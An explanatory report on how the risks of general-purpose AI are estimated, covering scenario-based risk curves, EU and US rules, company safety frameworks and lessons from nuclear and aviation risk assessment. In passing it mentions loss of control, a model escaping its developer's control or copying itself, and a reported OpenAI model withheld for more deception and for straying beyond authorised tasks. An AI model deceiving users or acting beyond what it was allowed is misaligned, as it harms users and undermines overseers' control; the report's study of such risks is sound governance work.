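# Estimating the severity and likelihood of harm from general-purpose AI: why the methods are immature and what would validate them

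## What is a risk estimate for general-purpose AI?

A risk estimate for a general-purpose AI system states which harms the system could cause or worsen, how likely each one is within a given period, and how bad it would be. Companies need these estimates to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and laws in Europe and California now call for them. The practice is young, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that the field has no consensus on what the state of the art is. The vocabulary is much older than AI and comes mostly from nuclear engineering and product-safety standards.

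General-purpose AI is AI that can perform many different tasks, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns patterns from very large amounts of text and can then draft a contract, debug a program or explain a chemical reaction. Other firms build the same model into their own products, adjust it with further training and connect it to tools such as web browsers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what such a system can do depends on how people prompt it and on the tools and products around it, which makes misuse hard to foresee. Safety engineers normally begin with the intended use. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) advises anyone starting a risk assessment to first write a very clear description of the "as planned" scenario, in which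 everything goes right. A general-purpose model has thousands of these scenarios, and its developer does not know most of them.

### Hazard, harm and risk

*Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Discrimination and election manipulation fit awkwardly into this definition of harm, so an estimate that includes them needs a broader definition.

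Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use the ocean to explain the difference between hazard and risk. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowing boat but small in a liner. Similarly, a model that can find flaws in other people's software is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can use it and what obstacles they face.

A risk estimate needs a unit of severity, such as deaths or money lost, and a likelihood for a defined event over a stated period. "A 5% chance of a serious cyberattack" means little until someone defines "serious" and specifies the period.

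### Risk as a set of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick break the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They define risk as the set of all triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*), where *s* is a scenario, *p* is its probability and *x* is its damage.

Suppose a company releases a model that is good at writing software, and an analyst considers three ways criminals might use it over the following year. The numbers are invented, and to keep the sums simple, at most one of the three uses occurs.

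| Scenario | Probability within the year | Loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails empty a firm's bank account | 20% | $1 million | 24.5% |
| Malicious software locks the records of a hospital chain | 4% | $50 million | 4.5% |
| An attack cuts the power to a region for several days | 0.5% | $2 billion | 0.5% |

The last column comes from adding up the probabilities from the bottom row. Plotted against the loss, it gives a falling staircase, which Kaplan and Garrick treat as a rough version of a smooth "risk curve":

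```
Chance of a loss at least this large (one year)

24.5% |--------+
      |        |
 4.5% |        +------------+
      |                     |
 0.5% |                     +------------+
      |                                  |
   0% +--------+------------+------------+----->
              $1m          $50m         $2bn    (not to scale)
```

Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives a single number, the expected value. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an engineering textbook, lists this as one possible measure of risk, in units such as euros per year. In this example it is $0.2 million + $2 million + $10 million, or $12.2 million a year. But there would be no loss in about three years out of four, and more than four-fifths of the figure comes from an event with a chance of one in 200. A product that cost its users exactly $12.2 million every year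 would have the same expected value, though a government planning for blackouts would be unlikely to treat the two alike. Kaplan and Garrick reject "probability times consequence" as a definition of risk for this reason, arguing that a single number is "not a big enough concept".

The list of scenarios is also never complete. Critics raised this objection to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early attempt to calculate the chance of a catastrophic nuclear accident. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the objection and proposed adding a last row, with its own probability, for everything the analyst has not thought of. Analysts can always base that probability partly on the fact that nothing of the kind has happened yet. This fact is informative for a type of reactor that has run for decades, but it tells us very little about an AI model released last month, for which the last row could easily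 outweigh the named ones.

The percentages in the table are subject to two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance variation, which no amount of study removes. Even an analyst who knew the true rate of attacks on hospitals could not say whether one would happen this year. The second is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more evidence can reduce. Nobody knows the true rate, so the 4% in the table might really be 1% or 10%. Kaplan and Garrick separate the two by using "frequency" for what many repetitions would show and "probability" for a degree of confidence. Their full description of a risk is therefore a family of curves. The 90% curve, for example, gives a frequency for each level of damage, and the analyst is 90% sure that the true frequency is no higher.

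For AI, these curves are far apart. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic. There is almost no historical data, and outside researchers often cannot examine the models. Developers also have no blueprint that explains how a model works, because they produce it by fitting billions of numbers to data, not by assembling parts whose function they know.

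### From estimate to decision

Estimation is one step in a longer process. ISO's *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018) is a guideline for organisations of every kind, which ISO confirmed in 2023 and has since marked for revision. It divides risk assessment into identification (finding and describing the risks), analysis (working out their nature and, where appropriate, their level) and evaluation (comparing the result with criteria the organisation set beforehand). Estimation is part of analysis. Guide 51 sets out more concrete steps for products. The assessor identifies the likely users, then the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then the hazards. The assessor then estimates the risk and judges whether it is tolerable. If it is not, the designer reduces it and the assessment starts again.

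ISO 31000 and Guide 51 define risk slightly differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones and is judged against the organisation's own goals. Ziosi et al. and Touzet et al. both prefer the Guide 51 definition for advanced AI. This seems right, since much of the possible harm would fall on people outside the company doing the assessment.

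Judging whether a risk is tolerable takes more than measurement. ISO/IEC ties tolerable risk to "the current values of society". Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a sensible person accepts a risk only for its benefits, and only when there is no safer or cheaper way to get them. Two people can therefore agree on the entire risk curve and still disagree about whether to release the model.

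A risk estimate can be qualitative, semi-quantitative or fully quantitative. A qualitative estimate uses words, such as a "high" likelihood or a "severe" impact. A semi-quantitative, or banded, estimate puts the risk in a range, such as between one in 1,000 and one in 100 per year. The UK government's National Risk Register uses this approach to place threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid, or risk matrix. A fully quantitative estimate gives a number or a probability distribution, for example a 5% probability that AI-assisted attacks cause more than $1 billion of damage in a year.

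Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, favour numerical estimates because people can find out when they are wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures do not change, its builders know they have to re-examine it. They could defend a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" after almost any outcome. However, ISO warns that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, and Ziosi and colleagues add that scores can create a false sense of precision. A figure with two decimal places may be based on a guess. When the evidence supports no more than an order of magnitude, a range with stated limits is more honest than a precise figure.

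### Capability, propensity and risk

Most of what developers publish about the dangers of their models concerns capability, meaning what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues object to treating capability as a measure of risk. A capability is a source of risk, and a capability score is an input to a risk model, whose output must be in units of harm and likelihood.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that can find the best way to assign staff to tasks but still favours men for the senior roles. It also expresses the difference between capability and propensity mathematically. In a standard model from educational testing, the chance of success on a task is σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)). Here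 *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, *a* sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. More ability therefore never lowers the chance of success. The paper's formula for a propensity multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when the propensity *θ* is between a lower and an upper limit. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), and a model can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless.

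Their experiments used instructions to push the propensities of six families of language models in one direction or the other. Propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on other tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either did alone. The effect of instructions matters for risk estimates because a tester measures a model's propensity under one set-up, and a customer who writes different instructions may get a different propensity.

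Risk also depends on the setting, including who has access and what the system can reach (its "affordances", such as an internet connection or permission to run code). Murray and colleagues quote a formula from Anna Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse leads to harm. In an invented example, a model can certainly write working attack code, so the first probability is 1. If anyone with a credit card can use the model, the other two might be 30% and 10% over a year, which gives a 3% probability of harm. If only a bank's own security staff can use it, the probability of misuse might fall to 1% and the result to 0.1%. The model would get the same score on a capability test in both cases. Jackson and colleagues therefore focus on whole AI systems, including their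 tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone.

### Baseline and uplift

Criminals attacked hospitals before language models existed, so an estimate of what AI adds to the risk needs a baseline, which is the risk that would exist without the AI system in question. The increase over that baseline is the uplift. Murray and colleagues calculate risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, the baseline is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the risk triples to $60 million a year, and the uplift is $40 million.

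The result depends heavily on the baseline, and baselines vary. Murray and colleagues compare against attackers who make little or no use of AI. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Comparing a model with its predecessor can hide a steady rise in risk. If each of five releases increases risk by 10% over the previous one, each comparison looks harmless, but the risk ends up 61% above where it started.

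### When an estimate deserves trust

An assessment is reliable when repeated assessments of the same thing agree. Romero and colleagues ran this kind of check on their test questions for propensities. One language model wrote each question to fit a certain range on a seven-level scale, and a second model judged the range without seeing the first one's answer. The two ranges matched exactly on 30.5% of the 8,374 questions, and both ends were within one level on 83.2%. As Romero and colleagues note, the check covers only the questions and does not estimate any AI system's propensity.

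Evaluators can agree on a risk estimate that is wrong. For example, five laboratories could give a model the same hacking exercise, allow it one attempt without tools, and all find that an attempt succeeds about 4% of the time. That result would understate what a criminal could do with the model, because a criminal can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of thirty succeeds is about 70%, and better tools would raise it further.

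Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an analyst gives each of 200 events a 10% chance, about 20 should happen. Validation is broader and means evidence that a method's estimates are accurate enough for the decision they inform. A tenfold error may not matter when choosing between two safeguards if it affects the estimates for both equally, but it could invalidate a finding that the risk is below a legal limit.

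Writers on AI risk sometimes use "validated" more loosely. Murray and colleagues describe their method as "validated through extensive application" to cyberattacks, but acknowledge in the same paper that the scarcity of data on actual harm from AI makes it hard to validate risk models empirically. Repeated application can show that analysts are able to carry out a method, but checking whether its numbers are right requires comparing them with what happens in the world.

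## Which laws and company policies already rely on such estimates?

The European Union's AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the published safety policies of twelve AI companies all depend on judgments of how dangerous a model is. The EU's rules are the most explicit, because companies that sign the official Code of Practice promise to estimate the probability and severity of harm. But the Code allows almost any form of estimate and does not name a method. California's law mostly holds companies to the approach they publish, and the companies' policies rely mainly on tests of what a model can do.

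### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines risk essentially as Guide 51 does, as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this wording.

According to the European Commission's website, the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans systems in the top level, such as those for social scoring. From December 2026 the ban also covers "nudification" apps, which generate sexual images of people without their consent. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or examines visa applications, will have to assess and reduce the risks before selling the systems. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the Act requires only disclosure, so that people know they are dealing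 with a machine. It adds no rules for the rest, which make up most of the AI in use in Europe.

A system's risk level depends on its use. Recruitment software is high-risk because lawmakers listed recruitment as a high-risk use, and nobody has to calculate a probability of harm before the duties apply. The duties are not yet in force. Cooley, a law firm, reports that an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

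Sorting by use does not work for a model with thousands of uses, so the AI Act has a separate class for the most powerful models, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A systemic risk is specific to those capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum probability for the harm.

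The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would need less than twelve days to do that many. A company can calculate this figure before testing anything, but computation predicts capability only roughly, and capability is only one of the things that determine risk. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. It also provides for the threshold to change as training becomes more efficient, and the Commission has the power to change it.

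The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety rules have already complained about the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. They wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 companies at the frontier, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. Many of those models would be well behind the best ones by then.

Companies with a model in this class have had to assess and reduce its systemic risks since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. According to a European Commission notice, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers technical discussions with companies and keeps its formal powers in reserve. It sent its first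 formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but most of the relevant companies have signed it as their way of complying with the Act. Its rules on risk are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Every signatory must examine four risks:

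- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios, gathers outside information such as incident records and expert interviews, and tests the model. It must then carry out "risk modelling", which the Code describes as a structured process for specifying how the risk could materialise, and then "estimate the probability and severity of harm". It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

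The Code says very little about how to do the estimating. Estimates can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and companies can express them as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in any other adequate format. The Code gives three examples:

| Form of estimate | Example in the Code |
|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "moderate" or "critical" |
| Qualitative matrix | "probability: unlikely" × "impact: high" |
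| Quantitative matrix | "X-Y%" × "X-Y EUR damage" |

So one company could describe the cyberattack risk from its model as "moderate", while another reports a 1–3% chance of €1 billion to €5 billion in damage from a very similar model. Both formats are permitted, but the AI Office could not tell whether the companies disagreed, and only the second estimate could be checked for calibration.

The Code's instructions for testing models are much more detailed. Tests must produce accurate results in the test setting, provide evidence about behaviour outside it, and be reproducible by others. Testers must try as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the criminals in the scenario would. The Code lists suitable qualifications for testers, such as a PhD or three years of relevant work, and suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. It gives no comparable guidance for the people who turn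 test results into a probability of harm.

The rules on acceptable risk show the same preference for capability. For each of the four named risks, the company must set risk tiers that are measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities". The tiers "may additionally incorporate" risk estimates, so a company can leave them out. It must also keep a safety margin and justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. That justification requires a risk model. For example, a company might set a tier at the ability to break into a particular simulated network without help. To show that a model below this tier is safe enough to release, it has to connect the simulated network with attacks on real ones, including how many people would try and how much damage they would do.

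Signatories also have to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. These forecasts are unusual among the Code's estimates because anyone who can see them will be able to check within a few years whether they were right.

The drafters knew they were asking for something difficult. In one recital they invoke the precautionary principle for risks where the scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment", and in another they call finding the most effective safety methods "an evolving challenge".

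### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) to publish a framework for managing risk, including from models they use only internally. As signed in September 2025, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The law sets clear thresholds for severity but does not give a probability at which a risk becomes "material".

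Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. This could reward vague commitments, because a company that promises to stop at a measured threshold is easier to find in violation than one that says it "may consider" stopping.

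New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can fairly easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but will find it much harder to check whether the company was right to conclude from them that the risk was low.

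### Company frameworks

The frameworks that these laws refer to began as voluntary promises. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, a group of developers agreed to publish policies on severe risks. Twelve of them have done so, and six others, including Mistral AI, have not. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek neither made the promise nor published a framework.

Most of the frameworks use "if-then" rules. If tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, the company must apply certain safeguards, and if it cannot, it should stop. Stelling and colleagues examined the versions in force in 2025. OpenAI's had two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". One of the few thresholds with a number concerned AI that improves AI. A model would reach it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's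 policy (version 2.2, which a third version replaced in February 2026) tied safeguards to ascending AI Safety Levels. At the third level, people with realistic resources had to be "highly unlikely" to consistently get dangerous help from the model. Google DeepMind used "Critical Capability Levels", which it linked to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe".

These are capability thresholds. A risk threshold would also say how much harm the company is prepared to accept, and at what probability. Some companies have supplied the first half:

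| Source | Deaths or injuries | Money | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Not stated |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion | Not stated |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind's framework | "Severe harm", undefined | Undefined | Not stated |

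An attack costing $50 billion would be far above xAI's limit and far below OpenAI's. The empty last column matters even more, because OpenAI could accept a 1% annual chance of severe harm or a one-in-a-million chance, and either would be consistent with what it has published. Google DeepMind specified even less for the risk that a model pursues aims of its own, calling its thresholds "exploratory" and attaching no risk acceptance criteria to them.

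OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to relax their safeguards in some cases. Anthropic's policy let it do so if another developer released an equally dangerous model without such safeguards, since "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This reasoning describes uplift correctly, but if every company follows it, the total risk can gradually rise, just as it can when a company compares each model only with its predecessor.

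Cohere, a developer of AI for businesses, left models that act or copy themselves autonomously out of its risk framework, arguing that studies of how likely this is to cause harm are limited in "methodological maturity and transparency". That is a fair description of the research, but a poorly measured risk may still be large, and a framework that covers only well-measured risks will tend to miss new ones.

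OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can make a release decision without a risk estimate. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company cancelled the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The reported reasons for the cancellation did not include a probability of harm.

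The decision may well have been right, because a company does not need to know the chance of a disaster to hold back a model that keeps deceiving its users. Passing the same tests is a weaker reason to release a model, which could still pose an unacceptable risk if the tests missed something or if millions of people used it.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Firm commitments scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do. Two researchers who had not done the initial scoring reviewed every score for consistency.

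Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI came second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would score 54% overall. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four groups of criteria. Companies can copy risk committees and internal audits from banking, but they have no comparable model for calculating the risk of an AI system.

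Risk modelling was part of the first group. Meta scored highest on it with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%, and the other ten scored between 4% and 29%. Meta earned its score by publishing concrete scenarios, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, and the abilities a model would need for each. xAI described five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. These are the start of a risk model, but no company published a probability or severity for any of its scenarios. Cohere rated some harms from "low" to "very high" without connecting the ratings to scenarios, and the chipmaker NVIDIA didn't connect its formula (likelihood × severity × observability) to scenarios either. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

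The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company can score badly despite good private practices or score well despite breaking its promises. xAI promised to share test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. The scores also cannot show whether a threshold is in the right place. The authors all worked at SaferAI, and they disclose that this non-profit helped to write the framework of G42, the third-placed company. Rankings also change with the criteria. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a project that looks at a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The finding about missing probabilities is more solid than the ranking, since anyone can confirm it by reading the frameworks.

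### No agreed "state of the art"

The Code of Practice lacks detail, but it requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods of risk modelling and risk estimation, so that the standard rises as the science improves. The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as what the companies themselves accept as working best. Neither definition names a method or gives a test for whether one qualifies.

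Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, note that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to settle competing claims about what qualifies as state of the art, or when to update the standard. They propose that a method should qualify if it is feasible, its benefits justify its burden, and outsiders can verify it. They want both independent experts and the companies to contribute, and the AI Office to make the formal assessment. The Future Society's summary of the proposal (2026) adds a public register of approved methods, with restricted access to sensitive details.

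Companies would at least learn from a register what the AI Office expects. But under the proposal, peer review, independent reproduction or expert judgement would count as support for a method, and a method of estimating risk could have all three and still give wrong results.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the rules give companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so their results are hard to compare. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that the EU Act, SB 53 and the Seoul commitments leave the details of risk assessment largely undefined. Legislators had no established method to write into law because the field has no consensus on which methods are best. The AI Office can now fine a company for assessing its risks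 badly, but it has no accepted standard for a good assessment.

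## Why do nuclear and aviation risk methods not carry over directly?

In probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown by breaking the accident down into smaller failures, most of which have happened many times, and combining their probabilities. The method works best when analysts can list the ways a system can fail, the design stays the same for years, and the parts have records of past failures. General-purpose AI meets none of these conditions well. Engineers also still disagree about how accurate the nuclear estimates are, so even a faithful copy of the method would not guarantee a correct estimate for AI.

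### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Causes under an AND gate must all occur, while any one cause under an OR gate is enough. In the invented example below, a reactor's emergency cooling system has two pumps that run on the same power supply, and either pump can provide all the cooling needed.

```
          No emergency cooling (0.11%)
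                      |
                      OR
           +----------+-----------+
           |                      |
    Both pumps fail       Power supply fails
        (0.01%)                (0.1%)
           |
          AND
      +----+-----+
      |          |
   Pump A     Pump B
   fails      fails
    (1%)       (1%)
```

The chance that both pumps fail is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, and adding the 0.1% chance of a power failure gives a total of about 0.11%. Nearly all of that comes from the power supply, so adding a second power supply would reduce the risk far more than adding a third pump. Engineers can use this finding even if they do not trust the total.

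The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If one in ten pump failures has a cause that also disables the other pump, the chance of losing both rises from 0.01% to about 0.1%, and the chance of losing the cooling roughly doubles.

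An event tree starts with an initial failure and runs forwards in time, branching wherever a safety system either works or fails. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years on a given reactor, the emergency cooling is the system analysed in the fault tree, and the containment building lets radioactive material escape in one meltdown out of ten.

```
Pipe breaks (1 in 1,000 per year)
  |
  +-- cooling works (99.89%) ---> no meltdown:          1 in 1,000
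  |
  +-- cooling fails (0.11%)
        |
        +-- building holds (90%) ---> contained meltdown: 1 in 1 million
        |
        +-- building fails (10%) ---> radioactive release: 1 in 9 million
```

Multiplying along the lowest branch gives about one release per reactor every 9 million years. That rate is too low to measure directly, since even 400 such reactors would average less than one release every 20,000 years, but engineers can count broken pipes and failed pumps.

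### How the method gained authority

Early attempts to calculate the chance of a reactor accident went badly. Bartel describes a 1957 government study for which some experts refused to give any probability, because a number would suggest that the probability could be known. In the mid-1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. At the lower figure, the average wait for an accident would be about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The Atomic Energy Commission, NRC's predecessor, recognised that the contractor could not estimate common-cause failures properly, and it never published the study.

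The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power. It used event trees to map thousands of possible accidents and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. Commercial US reactors of the types studied had run for a combined total of only about 200 years without melting any fuel, so the team had no meltdown rate to measure. The study estimated the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction (one in 4,000 to one in 100,000).

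Members of Congress worried that the study's summary made these results look too certain, and the NRC asked seven experts to review it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound but the error bounds "greatly understated". The reviewers could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had too little data in many cases, had handled common-cause failures inadequately, and had explained its calculations so obscurely that other experts struggled to check them. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established.

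The NRC accepted the criticism in January 1979. In a policy statement sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commission said it did not consider the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable. It still wanted its staff to use the method more widely. Staff could use it to compare designs or accident sequences, but they could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

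Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed, and the operators shut down pumps they needed. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks like this mattered more than people thought, at a time when most safety work concentrated on large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. But Bartel points out that the study's trees did not include operators turning off the pumps because they had misread a meter.

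After the accident, NRC and the industry invested in better data and in studies of fires, earthquakes and human error. NRC also began to analyse precursor events, lesser failures that contain some of the steps leading to a severe one. The nuclear industry was unusually well placed to do this because the law already required plants to report safety failures, and resident inspectors could easily detect a plant that did not (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). Analysts went through about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They placed each one on an event tree and calculated the probability of the remaining steps to core damage.

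The precursors implied a rate of severe core damage of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for a meltdown. The precursor estimate was high partly because it included Three Mile Island, one of three major events that NRC singled out. For 1980–81 the same approach gave 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, about three times the study's figure. Sattison attributes the fall partly to more reliable systems and extra protective features, but the large difference between neighbouring periods also reflects the method's sensitivity to a few serious events.

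The NRC became more confident in probabilistic methods as data accumulated. Its 1990 study of five plants drew on 15 more years of research and operation and found the plants safer than Rasmussen's team had. In 1995 the commission called for more use of probabilistic methods in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. The precursor programme still runs, and *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 event reports for 2024, of which the NRC analysed 24 as potential precursors.

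### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

Aviation regulators set limits on system failures by working backwards from an acceptable accident rate. Historically, a serious accident happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators therefore decided that, in new designs, system faults should cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, they then assumed that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident and divided the target among them, so each may occur at most once per billion flight hours.

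The figure of 100 was assumed for convenience rather than counted. The target is also too strict to check by testing. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. Manufacturers therefore have to calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. The rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, a safeguard that does not depend on the calculation.

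Regulators also make exceptions where they cannot calculate a probability. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability requirements. The FAA says the probability of an evacuation "cannot be determined" because too many different things can lead to one. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. This is a useful precedent for AI because it shows that a mature safety regulator can impose strict requirements without calculating a probability.

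The Space Shuttle shows what can happen when an organisation estimates a risk but has no agreed way to check the estimate. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of risk, and management gave the lowest. Feynman noted that, by management's figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

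NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia. At a loss rate of one in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights is about 39%. At one in 100,000, it is about one in a million. The engineers' estimate was clearly better, but the evidence for this came from two disasters.

### How accurate are the nuclear estimates?

The nuclear record is harder to interpret. Bartel reports that Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis committee, later judged most of the Reactor Safety Study's accident frequencies "more or less right". The precursor analysis for the 1970s suggested that the study's meltdown estimate was much too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concludes instead that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and its error range too small by a factor of 13.

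Actual accidents have not settled how often reactor cores melt. Commercial reactors in the United States have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and Three Mile Island is the only large water-cooled one whose core has melted. The chance of exactly one meltdown in that time would be about 19% if the true rate were one in 20,000 reactor-years, and about 21% if the rate were ten times higher. Half a century of operation therefore gives little basis for choosing between two estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

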